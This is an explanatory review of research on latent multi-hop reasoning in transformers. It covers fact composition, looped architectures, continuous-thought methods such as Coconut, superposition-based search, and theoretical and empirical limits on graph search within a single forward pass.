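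The problem with isolated second facts seems to be that the upper layers don't learn to look them up. Given "John Lennon's spouse is", the model's lower layers retrieve Ono by layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn that state into an output, so they aren't trained to find Ono from Lennon. The researchers checked this by using a single matrix to predict the final layer's state from the layer-5 state. The prediction was almost exact for single facts and much worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to look up a fact.

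The researchers then tested the remedy this suggests by training only layer 5 and above on the isolated facts, with the entity and relation presented as internal states instead of words. The model improved substantially on the questions it had been failing, even though it saw no new two-hop examples. The training may have added the missing facts to the upper layers, as Wang's explanation requires, or taught those layers to use facts in a new form. In either case, the model had lacked practice using the second fact from the middle of a forward pass.

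### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer should not need this extra practice, because it can use a fact stored in its layers for both lookups. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of their model let it combine isolated facts, though slowly. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports the same benefit for a looped four-layer model. In Zhang's results (see the table above), looping raised accuracy on invented facts from near chance to 84 per cent or more.

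Looping also changes how the model represents the bridge entity. Zhang's group compared the model's state for this entity after layer 5 with its first-layer state when the entity's name appears in the input. The *cosine similarity* between the two, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

But looping doesn't guarantee this alignment. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model on two invented worlds with 5,000 facts each and no entities in common. All the two-hop examples came from the first world. On new questions, the model scored 71.1 per cent in the first world but only 8.3 per cent in the second.

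After the first run through the layers, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both worlds. The same layers also knew the second fact. Yet the state at that position had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the embedding of the bridge entity, which is what the layers would receive if the name were in the text. Fu and colleagues therefore changed the state between the two runs, without any further training:

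new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the top-ranked token

With α at 0.1, accuracy in the second world rose from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent. With α at about 0.5, accuracy was close to 100 per cent in both worlds. The researchers chose where to intervene, but the model supplied the bridge entity itself. The experiment is therefore close to a direct test of the idea that a state can be good at producing a name but work poorly as a substitute for it. The idea holds, at least in this small model.

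DiscoLoop builds the correction into the architecture. Between runs, it turns the prediction at every position into a weighted mixture of token embeddings and adds that mixture to the state. It reached near-perfect accuracy in both invented worlds, and about 95 per cent on isolated facts written as simple English sentences. Fu and colleagues also trained models with 440 million weights on ordinary text. In these models, DiscoLoop raised the average score on seven standard tests from 49.3 to 50.5. The gain is small, and the tests don't isolate two-hop reasoning.

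The number of two-hop examples seems to matter for looped models too. The model in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* was trained on about seven for each fact, and Zhang's was trained on a similar number. Fu's plain looped model was trained on two for each fact in the first world and failed in the second.

### Learned, then lost

Wang's and Fu's groups trained models on invented worlds to predict only the answer to each question. Language models learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) asked whether this difference matters. They used two separate worlds, as Fu and colleagues had, and wrote the facts in a miniature language, in which our example would be "Imagine's performer's spouse is Yoko Ono".

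A model that works out "Imagine's performer's spouse" by stepwise recall should have retrieved Lennon by the time it has read "Imagine's performer's". But the model is trained to predict every token, and the next word is "spouse", so training pushes its internal state at that point towards the next relation and away from Lennon.

The researchers built a family of looped models, called Baton. From the design of these models and the failures they observed, they then proposed three conditions that help a model to combine isolated facts:

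- Both lookups use the same computation that answers single-fact questions.
- The bridge entity enters the second lookup as a token embedding, as if its name had been in the text.
- The second run can't copy an answer that the first run has already found.

The last condition is that the second run must practise retrieving the fact itself. In "John Lennon's spouse is", the first run can already find Ono, and if the second run copies her name, it learns nothing about getting from Lennon to Ono. One Baton variant allowed this copying, and its accuracy on isolated facts peaked at 85 per cent on average and then fell to 29. Hiding the first run's answer from the second raised the final accuracy to 80 per cent.

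The most robust variant, Baton-Q₀, works out the bridge entity in a separate stream of states that has no prediction task of its own. When trained only on answers, it reached 99 per cent on two-hop questions about isolated facts and kept almost all of that accuracy. It did worse when trained on every token, peaking at 78 per cent on average and then falling to 49, with individual runs ending between 14 and 86 per cent. A simpler variant without the separate stream went from nearly 100 per cent to zero when trained on every token.

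Zhang and Chen also tested the second condition by passing on the bridge entity's internal state instead of its embedding. The model still identified the right bridge entity at least 99.9 per cent of the time, but no run ended with more than 3 per cent of the answers right. They had predicted this failure, which adds to the evidence from Fu's intervention.

The decline in Baton-Q₀ is harder to explain. Several relations could follow "Imagine's performer's", but the training data contain only some of them, so the model might have been learning which ones happened to be included. When the researchers trained it to predict the exact frequencies of possible next words in the training data, instead of one next word at a time, the average peak rose to 93 per cent and the final score to 73. Also removing the chance differences in which relations were included gave no further gain, and accuracy still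 declined. It stayed at 99 per cent or above only when the researchers also limited training on two-hop sentences to the answer.

In nearly every run, the model still found the right bridge entity for at least 86 per cent of the questions at the end of training, and it still knew all the single facts, but it could no longer do the second lookup. A model can therefore lose the ability to answer correctly even though it still knows both facts and can find the link between them, and nobody yet knows why.

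The experiments used small models and one sentence template, and the results are sensitive to details. DiscoLoop never scored above 1.2 per cent on isolated facts in this miniature language, although it had done very well in Fu's experiments. When Zhang and Chen encoded word positions differently, Baton-Q₀ lost some accuracy even when trained only on answers. Their results mean that success under answer-only training is weak evidence that a looped model trained on ordinary text would also succeed. They don't show that ordinary language models lose the ability to compose facts during pretraining.

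### More hops need more examples

Even when a model has practised the facts, it needs much more training to connect longer chains of them. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on 500 invented people connected by 20 relations. For two-hop questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", 20,000 training questions were enough for 99.9 per cent accuracy on new ones. To pass 80 per cent, the model needed 10 times as many training questions for three hops and 100 times as many for four. With 250 people and 10 relations, the factors were 5 and 20.

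Longer questions need more training examples mainly because there are more possible combinations of relations, not because there are more steps. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible sequences of two relations, 8,000 of three and 160,000 of four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. But the model doesn't need to see every combination. With all the relations allowed, it needed 2 million four-hop examples, an eighth of the 16 million possible questions, whereas the two-hop training set contained half of the possible two-hop questions.

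The trained model worked in steps. Patching showed that the first bridge entity mattered mainly in the first layer, the second in the next two layers, and later ones deeper still. Yao and colleagues also prove that the required number of layers, L, must grow with the number of hops, k, if the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting person:

L ≥ k ÷ (8 × p × d × H)

Here p is the numerical precision in bits, d the width of the state and H the number of attention heads. The formula is correct but far too loose to show how deep a real model has to be. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, the divisor is about 1.2 million, so a single layer satisfies the formula for any chain anyone would ask about. The evidence that depth limits models even on short chains comes from the experiments.

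Teaching short chains first greatly reduced the amount of training data required. A model trained on two hops, then three, then four needed only 5 times the original number of questions at the final stage, instead of 100 times. Mixing all lengths from the start helped much less. The staged model could build on lookups it had already learned, but it still needed more data for each added hop.

### From invented facts to real ones

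Models don't fail as completely on real facts as they do in these experiments. Frontier models answer many two-hop questions that nobody is likely to have written down, and even very small models answer some. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights on 20 familiar chains. The models recalled nearly all the single facts, and each answered 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly, though some of these answers may have been memorised because the chains are well known. When the models were wrong, they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. They had completed the first lookup but not the second.

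Unlike the invented worlds, pretraining presents a fact in many contexts, sometimes naming its subject and sometimes only describing it, which should help a model connect facts. For example, "the singer's wife, Yoko Ono" may give a model practice in getting from Lennon to Ono without his name. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, each bridge entity appeared in two single facts and at most one two-hop fact, which may have been too little for training to favor composition.

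But training on realistic text doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained models on facts about 100,000 invented individuals and asked two-hop questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For people left out of the two-hop training, the models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday, but they almost never combined the two facts.

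Evidence from pretrained models also suggests that the form of the bridge entity matters outside toy models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) changed facts in three pretrained models and then asked two-hop questions that depended on the new facts. With three common editing methods, the models answered 36 to 45 per cent of the questions correctly when the state at the bridge entity resembled the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14 to 24 per cent otherwise. A method that trains the state to resemble the new entity reached 71 per cent. Other causes must contribute too, since the models answered many questions incorrectly even when the form was right.

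The need for practice could also explain why models connect facts through countries much better than through years. Writers often describe a country without naming it and then mention its capital or its leader, but they seldom describe a year by someone's birth and then say who won that year's Nobel Prize. Nobody has counted such sentences in a training set to test this. The explanation fits Greenblatt's chains less well, because very few texts can have used Tesla's age at death to look up an element. Gemini 3 Pro answered more than half of his two-hop questions, so either its training gave it enough practice at looking up "element 86" as a second step in other contexts, or large models learn a more general way of connecting facts than the small ones in these experiments.

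## Does a model consider several intermediate concepts at once?

Most of the experiments so far looked for a single bridge entity. But the logit lens gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and other candidates may also score highly in a model's middle layers. If those candidates contribute to the answer, the model is doing something closer to search than to stepwise recall.

A model can assign probability to several answers without searching through intermediate concepts. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it might give some probability to both Yoko Ono and Linda McCartney simply because both married famous musicians. This is *uncertainty over answers*, and it requires no intermediate concept. With *parallel candidates*, John Lennon and Paul McCartney would both be active in the middle layers, each raising the probability of his own wife's name. *Systematic expansion*,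 as in a breadth-first search, would activate everything linked to the song, relevant or not.

### From countries to capitals

Shalev and colleagues looked for parallel candidates in four open models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They took 6,547 prompts of 14 types from Press's celebrity dataset. Each asks about the country where a celebrity was born, for example its capital or calling code. At every layer, they used the logit lens to record a score for each of 117 countries, without converting the scores to probabilities. They call this list of scores A1, and they call the last layer's scores for the possible final answers A2. Their hypothesis is that one multiplication leads from the first list to the second:

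A2 = Q2 × A1

Q2 is a matrix with a row for each final answer and a column for each country. It depends only on the second half of the question, such as "the capital of", so the same matrix should work for every celebrity.

Their banana example shows how this works. Suppose the middle layers give yellow a score of 10, brown 6 and green 4, and the question asks for the first letter of the colour. In an idealised Q2, each colour supports its own first letter with a weight of 1 and the other letters with a weight of 0:

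y = (1 × 10) + (0 × 6) + (0 × 4) = 10

b = (0 × 10) + (1 × 6) + (0 × 4) = 6

g = (0 × 10) + (0 × 6) + (1 × 4) = 4

The model answers "y", but "b" and "g" are also active, ranked in the same order as their colours. Shalev and colleagues used linear regression to estimate the real weights, fitting them on four-fifths of the prompts and testing on the rest.

On average, the country scores accounted for more than half of the variation in the final answers' scores (mean R² above 0.5) from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, the figure for the first digit of the calling code was 0.86. The country scores rose after the middle of the network and then fell as the final answers' scores rose, mostly because of the feed-forward layers.

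On average, the middle layers' country scores also predicted the final answers better than the same layers' answer scores did. This suggests that the country scores contain information the answer scores don't yet have. But the comparison isn't quite even. For calling codes, one regression could use 117 country scores and the other only nine digit scores, and more scores capture more of the model's state.

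To check whether the runners-up also match their own answers, the researchers ranked the countries by score and compared the top ten with the scores of the matching capitals or codes. The two orders were closely related. They argue that if yellow, brown and green rank in the same order as their first letters, y, b and g, the match is hard to explain as two unrelated facts about bananas. However, they averaged the scores over many prompts before comparing the orders, so the match may not hold for individual questions.

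### People who don't exist

Celebrities and the answers to the questions about them often appear together in training text, so a model might activate "France" and "Paris" separately, each because of the celebrity's name. Shalev and colleagues therefore invented 100 people and asked the same 14 types of question about them, reusing the matrices they had fitted on real celebrities. The country scores still accounted for more than 30 per cent of the variation in the answers on average, and for 61 per cent on questions about calling codes in the larger Llama 2.

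They also asked about attributes that few texts mention, such as the colour of a celebrity's favourite fruit. With newly fitted matrices, the scores for fruits explained 45 per cent of the variation in the colours. When the question asked for the fruit's first letter instead, they explained 28 per cent.

A memorised link from person to answer can't explain the results for invented people. But an Italian-sounding name might still bring up both "Italy" and "Rome" without either one affecting the other. Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test causality directly, and that their method can't handle categories without a clear token for each member, such as years, the type of bridge entity that models handled worst in Yang's tests.

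The interventions described earlier show that the leading candidate affects the answer, but they changed only one bridge entity at a time. To show that lower-ranked candidates also affect it, researchers would have to suppress "brown" in the banana question and check whether "b" becomes less likely while the likelihood of "y" stays the same.

Questions where several candidates lead to the same answer could also distinguish a model that considers candidates in parallel from one that recalls one fact at a time. Suppose a model gives a person's birthplace weights of 0.4 for the United States, 0.3 for France and 0.3 for Spain, and has to name the first digit of the country's calling code. It would answer 1 if it used only the most likely country, but 3 if it combined all the candidates, because the codes for France and Spain are 33 and 34, which together give that digit a weight of 0.6. Combining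 them is better here because 3 is more likely to be correct, so parallel processing is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about the first fact, whether or not it resembles a search.

### Guessing among the answers in the prompt

When the facts are in the prompt, a model can divide probability among several answers without connecting the facts that lead to any of them. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 on pairs of statements with invented names, such as "A is a species in the genus B" and "The genus B belongs to the family C", and asked for A's family. The model did well with one pair in the prompt. Adding a second, unrelated pair cut the probability of the right family by about half. With two to five pairs, the model gave the right family about the same probability as each of the wrong ones.

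To see how such guessing can arise, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts that each contained five chains of meaningless symbols. During about the first 400 training steps, it learned to guess evenly among the five possible answers. Around step 800, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

The early method works by cancellation. Take two chains, A → B → C and D → E → F. The model adds up every symbol that an arrow points to (B, C, E and F) and subtracts every symbol that an arrow starts from (A, B, D and E). Only C and F are left with positive scores, and they are equally likely. The model has found the ends of the chains, but it hasn't used the symbol in the question, so it would give the same two answers whether the question named A or D. It follows neither chain, although its output alone might suggest that it was weighing both.

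After the jump, the model worked in steps. The second layer used A to find B, and the third used B to find C. In theory, the number of layers needed could grow only with the logarithm of the number of hops, but the trained model used one layer per hop, plus one to prepare the symbols. Guo and colleagues also simulated the stepwise method alone, using only three adjustable numbers. The simulation had no early guessing phase but showed the same sudden improvement, which supports their view that learning the stepwise method caused the jump.

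Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one irrelevant one. The model learned to pick the right answer, and still did so when the prompt contained five chains. It had probably learned to follow the path from the question, because a rule for choosing between exactly two chains wouldn't work with five. They inferred this from the model's answers, whereas they had traced the steps directly in the small transformer.

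Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the best current models don't typically guess this way. The models Detkov and colleagues tested had no trouble with decoy chains in two-hop questions. In Guo's experiments, the model succeeded after training because it narrowed its attention to one path, not because it explored more of them.

### Vectors instead of words

Some researchers have changed how models reason so that they can keep several options open for longer. A model writing a chain of thought has to choose a word at every step, which usually commits it to one path. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut that removes this choice. After a forward pass, the model uses the last layer's state, called a *continuous thought*, as the input at the next position in place of a word's embedding. Each continuous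 thought requires another forward pass, so Coconut has more sequential steps available than a model that must answer at once.

GPT-2 first learned from solutions with every step written out. At each later stage of training, continuous thoughts replaced one more written step, until no written steps were left. The training never specified what a thought should contain, only that it should help the model predict the text that followed.

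Their main test, ProsQA, requires path-finding. The prompt states rules about invented concepts, such as "Every zumpus is a jompus", and asks a question like "Is Eva a boompus or a gerpus?" To answer, the model has to find the chain of rules that connects Eva to one of the two, and many of the rules lead elsewhere.

Hao and colleagues looked for signs of a search by making the model return to words after one or two thoughts. In one example, a character called Alex belongs to four categories. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 33 per cent, to "lempus" as the next concept. After two thoughts, it gave 87 per cent to "rorpus", which is reached through a different category, "grimpus", so it had not committed to lempus. Across the test questions, several concepts typically had substantial probability after the first thought, and fewer did after the second. The researchers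 compare this to a breadth-first search that also estimates how promising each option is.

But this model had almost settled on one option after two thoughts, whereas a breadth-first search keeps each option until it has been checked. The model's process looks more like a weighted shortlist. Hao's own comparisons also raise doubts about whether the model uses these thoughts to solve the puzzles. GSM8K, in the last column, is a set of school-level arithmetic problems.

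| Training | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut's stages, but no thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with a fixed filler token for each thought | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Coconut's thoughts, but no stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |

Staged training accounts for nearly all of the improvement on ProsQA. A model trained in the same stages but without continuous thoughts did almost as well as Coconut. On arithmetic, continuous thoughts raised accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points.

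### A whole frontier in one vector

A state could, in principle, hold everything that a breadth-first search has reached. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts can carry out such a search when the prompt lists the links of a graph. If V is the set of points that the search can reach from the start within c steps, then the thought after c steps is:

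thought = (1 ÷ √|V|) × (sum of the embeddings of all points in V)

Here |V| is the number of points in the set, and dividing by its square root keeps the vector's length at 1. Suppose the start, S, links to A and B, and A links to D. The first thought is (S + A + B) ÷ √3, and the second is (S + A + B + D) ÷ 2. Physicists call a sum of possible states a *superposition*, and Zhu and colleagues use the same term.

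The model uses two layers to get from one thought to the next. The first layer stores both ends of each link at that link's position in the prompt. In the second, the current thought attends to every link that starts from a point it already contains and adds the point at the other end. The feed-forward part then removes the small weights left on other points and gives the remaining points equal weight. This repeats until the search has covered the graph. The model then answers with whichever of the question's two destinations the final thought contains.

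The number of thoughts needed is about the graph's diameter, which is the most links needed to get from any point to any other. For a transformer of fixed depth that writes its steps in words, the best method known takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points. Nobody has proved that such a transformer needs that many steps, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The proof assumes that every token's embedding is at right angles to all the others, which requires a state with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. The smallest version of the standard GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so its embeddings must overlap, and each added point makes the others harder to read. Each point's weight also shrinks as the set grows, from 0.5 with 4 points to about 0.02 with 2,551, which is the number of points within two steps of a concept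 in a network where every concept leads to 50 new ones.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions that take three or four steps. It was nearly always right, while models trained with written steps or with answers alone scored about 75 per cent. Zhu and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained through the same stages without thoughts, a control that scored almost as well as Coconut in Hao's tests.

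The internal readings are better evidence of a search. At the first step, links from reachable points received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other links. The thoughts were also more similar to the embeddings of reachable points than to those of unreachable ones. The model therefore expanded many paths, but it gave more attention to the correct one. By the fourth step, links on the correct path scored 2.23 on average, compared with 0.61 for all links at the edge of the search and 0.29 for all reachable links.

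This preference might reflect the training, which always showed the correct path. To test this, the researchers trained another model whose target at each intermediate step was a randomly chosen point at the edge of the search. It was also nearly always right and favoured the correct path. Zhu and colleagues leave the explanation to later work. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training produces such states on the same kind of graph problem.

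This is the closest match so far to systematic expansion, but the conditions were favourable. The prompt contained the whole map, the model had been trained on this one task, and each step had its own forward pass. A model that recalls facts about John Lennon from its weights in a single pass has none of these advantages. The result also doesn't show how much of a search can fit into one pass when the map is in the prompt.

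### Does the model need its thoughts?

Even if a thought contains many options, the model may not use it. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this with four models of 7 or 8 billion weights, which they trained to reason with Coconut or in words. They then swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on academic subjects, so that each model had to answer one question with the reasoning from another.

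With written reasoning, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 percentage points. With continuous thoughts, it never fell by more than about 3 points, and only 8 to 23 per cent of answers changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders. That fairly describes these models on MMLU, but many MMLU questions test knowledge and may need few intermediate steps. The models had also learned to use their thoughts on a different task, logic puzzles. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would ignore its thoughts when it had to search.

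*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on ProsQA itself. The researchers added random noise to the thoughts, about a hundred times as large as the thoughts themselves. A Coconut model based on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights scored 99.4 per cent both with and without the noise, and one based on GPT-2 fell only from 97.8 to 89.0 per cent. On GSM8K, the noise cut the GPT-2 model's score from 34 to 4 per cent. So these models barely depend on their thoughts on ProsQA, the dataset that inspired the claim about breadth-first search.

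Cui and colleagues call this a shortcut. The model might be using a superficial cue in the questions, or it might be searching the graph in its ordinary layers while it reads the prompt. Tests that add noise or swap thoughts can't distinguish these explanations. The second explanation could also reconcile the results with Zhu's, since a model with only two layers has much less room than the 12-layer GPT-2 to find the path before its first thought.

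In at least one latent method, the model does rely on its thoughts. Cui and colleagues also tested CoLaR, which trains each thought to match the averaged embeddings of a few words of written reasoning. Noise lowered the Llama version's score on ProsQA from 98 to 61 per cent, where a random guess would be right half the time.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found continuous thoughts that held an intermediate result. They used CODI, a method in which a model learns to reason both in words and in continuous thoughts, and training makes its state just before the answer similar in both cases. Their small model had to repeatedly multiply by a number and add 1, with results wrapping around at 50. For example, starting from 7 and multiplying by 3 and then by 4, it should get 22 and then 89, which wraps to 39. They could read the intermediate result, 22 in this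 example, from all six thoughts. When they changed an earlier input so that the model gave wrong answers, restoring the original state at the first thought corrected about 80 per cent of those answers, and restoring it in the earlier layers at the second thought corrected about 70 per cent. Restoring it at later thoughts corrected none, although the result was still readable there.

With three steps, the model formed both intermediate results. With four or more, only the last one or two remained readable. Liang and Pan attribute this partly to the arithmetic. If results wrap around at 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible values, so the model can skip much of the earlier calculation. If they wrap around at a prime number instead, multiplying by anything except zero keeps different values different, so the model can't skip the early steps. On those problems, accuracy dropped and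 the intermediate results largely disappeared from the thoughts. Because each step has only one correct value, these problems test whether thoughts can hold the results of successive steps, not whether they can hold several candidates for the same step.

### More thoughts, fewer candidates

Cui and colleagues tested the breadth-first claim more directly, on GSM8K, where Coconut does need its thoughts. They changed the training so that GPT-2 could switch back to words after any number of thoughts. They then had it finish each problem in words 100 times, with some randomness, and counted the different continuations. For comparison, they had a model write the same number of steps in words before the random sampling began.

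| Steps taken | Different next steps, after thoughts | Different next steps, after words | Different final answers, after thoughts | Different final answers, after words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 25.5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 17.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 1.4 |

Thoughts left many more options open than words did, as Hao and colleagues had claimed. The number of possible next steps rose slightly and then fell, and the number of possible final answers fell throughout. If the model were expanding every path, the number of options should have grown with each step, so Cui and colleagues conclude that the model prunes its options as it goes.

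The counts don't measure how many paths the model represents, because a model that is unsure will also give varied answers when sampled at random. Some of those answers will be arithmetic slips rather than alternatives it had considered. A word problem also has no fixed set of next steps to list, so it is less clear than in ProsQA what a full expansion would look like. The result is good evidence against a frontier that keeps growing, but we can't tell from it whether the model keeps a weighted shortlist or is just unsure.

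Keeping options open didn't help the model choose the right one either. After five thoughts, at least one of the 100 answers was right for 69 per cent of problems, but the most common answer was right for only 39 per cent. After five written steps, both figures were 44 per cent. A breadth-first search tests each point it reaches against the goal, but the model seems to have no equally reliable way to recognise the right answer among its candidates.

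## Can a transformer search a graph in a single pass?

A model with continuous thoughts can search over several forward passes, but an ordinary model that must answer at once has only one. To test whether one is enough, researchers list every link of a graph in the prompt and ask the model to find a path. The model doesn't need to recall anything from its weights, so a wrong answer can't come from a missing fact. The researchers also control how many steps each problem takes.

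Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on graphs whose links run one way and never form a loop. Each prompt lists the links in random order and names a start and a goal, and the model must give the next point on any path between them. The researchers also wrote such problems as rules in English, such as that mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, animals with fur shed, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. Given that Alice is a mammal, the model must find the first step in proving that she can shiver. Two rules apply to mammals, and the model must look two steps ahead to see that only warm-bloodedness leads to shivering. They call this number of steps the *lookahead*.

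### Joining what each point can reach

The models that mastered the task used a method called *path-merging*. The state at each point's position stores a set of other points reachable from that point. At first, the set contains only direct neighbours. In each later layer, attention finds a point at the edge of the set, copies the set stored there, and merges the two sets.

Take a chain of nine points, A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I:

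| | Reach in links | A's set | C's set | E's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links stored | 1 | B | D | F |
| After one join | 2 | B, C | D, E | F, G |
| After two joins | 4 | B to E | D to G | F to I |
| After three joins | 8 | B to I | D to I | F to I |

In the third join, A copies the set of E, the furthest point it has reached. E's set already contains F to I, so A's reach grows from four links to eight in one layer. After n joins, the reach is 2ⁿ links. To answer the question, the model needs to find the neighbour of the start that is the goal or has the goal in its set. The model could also work in the other direction, storing for each point the points that lead to it.

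Path-merging explores many paths, but "parallel reachability" describes it more accurately than "breadth-first search". A breadth-first search from A would visit B, then C, then D, and would take eight rounds to reach I. In path-merging, C and E extend their sets at the same time as A, whether or not the question mentions them, and A reaches I by using a stretch of the route that E has already covered. The sets don't record how far away each point is, so unlike a breadth-first search, path-merging doesn't identify the shortest path. It does a lot of unnecessary work to save layers, which suits a transformer because a transformer has much more breadth than depth.

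To check that the models used this method, Saparov and colleagues changed the attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then used patching to find out which points each important attention step depended on. They counted a problem as explained if an unbroken series of joins brought every point on the path together at the position that gives the answer. Path-merging explained almost all of the trained models' answers on 2,000 test problems, and they did not find it in an untrained model. The trained models may also have used other methods on some problems.

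The trained models also didn't always join the largest sets available, which would have doubled the number of links covered with each join. The training problems didn't require this, because five such joins can cover 32 links and no problem had a lookahead above 20. This may be why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 or 14, but no higher.

### How many layers a search needs

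If reach doubles with every layer, the number of layers a search needs grows only with the logarithm of the path's length. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, had already proved that this much depth is enough. They compare a transformer to a large group of computers with little memory each. In every round, each computer processes what it holds and then sends messages to others. A transformer can reproduce such a procedure with one layer per round, plus one more. Computer scientists already had fast procedures of this kind for finding the connected parts of a graph, so it follows that

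layers needed = O(log D)

Here D is the largest distance, in links, between any two connected points, and O means "at most some constant times". Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers to follow a chain of k references through a sequence of symbols. The depth these models needed grew with log k, and their internal workings resembled the construction in the proof.

A transformer probably can't manage with much less depth, though this depends on an unproven conjecture that computers of this kind need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one ring of N points from two rings of half the size. Every point has two neighbours in both cases, so the difference only appears once information has travelled a long way. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that, if the conjecture holds, a shallower model would need either a state about as wide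 as the graph is large or an amount of filler that grows faster than any polynomial in the graph's size. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that filler gives a model more room but no more sequential steps.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) puts numbers on the guarantee. A transformer with d layers can decide whether two points are connected in any graph with at most

2^((d − 20) ÷ 2) points.

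The formula gives a single point for 20 layers, 64 points for 32 layers, and about a billion for 80. Yet the six-layer models that Saparov and colleagues trained could search graphs of up to 41 points. The formula therefore describes only what one particular construction is guaranteed to do, and real limits may be much higher. It also establishes only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

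Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, go further and prove that training can find suitable weights, but for a different task. Their model writes out a depth-first search, one move per forward pass. Two layers are enough for this. The first puts both ends of each link in one place, and the second scores the possible moves so that an unvisited neighbour always beats going back. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a model can also check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal within a limited distance:

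look-ahead = 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps

A model can look 3 steps ahead with four layers, 9 with six layers, and 129 with ten. The proof about training covers only the two-layer model, which has no such look-ahead. It also fixes the first layer in advance and uses training examples designed for the purpose. In the accompanying experiment, the model eventually chose correct moves in all 64,325 test positions, drawn from 300 random graphs of 16 points. Ma and Sojoudi have therefore proved that a transformer can learn to search by writing out its steps, but they have not proved that it can learn to search within a single pass, only that such a search is possible.

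### Why the training data matter

Whether a transformer learns to search depends heavily on its training examples. When Saparov and colleagues generated graphs at random, most had a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 almost never occurred. A model trained on these graphs did badly even at a lookahead of 5. Adding only long chains would have created clues, because the start would be the only point with no incoming link. The researchers therefore also added links into the start and extra points with varying numbers of connections, and generated every lookahead equally often. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these balanced examples was nearly perfect on all three types of graph they tested.

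Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, help explain this sensitivity. They gave two-layer transformers random graphs of 20 points and asked which pairs were connected. The models were nearly perfect on new random graphs, but on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, they almost never got every pair right. The models had learned to call two points connected if both had many links, which works on random graphs because points with many links usually belong to the same large group.

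The chains were not too long for a two-layer model. In a simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, each point can copy the set of any point whose set overlaps with its own. If both sets extend r links, they can overlap when the points are 2r links apart, and the copied set extends another r links beyond that. Reach therefore triples with each layer, from 1 to 3 to 9:

maximum distance = 3ᴸ links for L layers

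A chain of ten points has only nine links, so a two-layer model could have learned the correct method. Ye and colleagues prove that training problems within this limit push the simplified model towards the correct method, while problems beyond it push the model towards counting links. Beyond the limit, the correct method can't connect the most distant pairs, so training favours a rough guess that sometimes can. Harder training examples can therefore make a model worse at search. When the researchers trained only on graphs within the limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the correct method.

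Even within this limit, models struggle to learn to search larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models, which could in principle handle far longer paths than their graphs contained. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, until almost none did. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger models needed about as many examples as smaller ones to learn the task. Teaching models to write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers they needed, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. The researchers conclude that making models larger won't by itself produce robust search, although they allow that much larger models or different training might.

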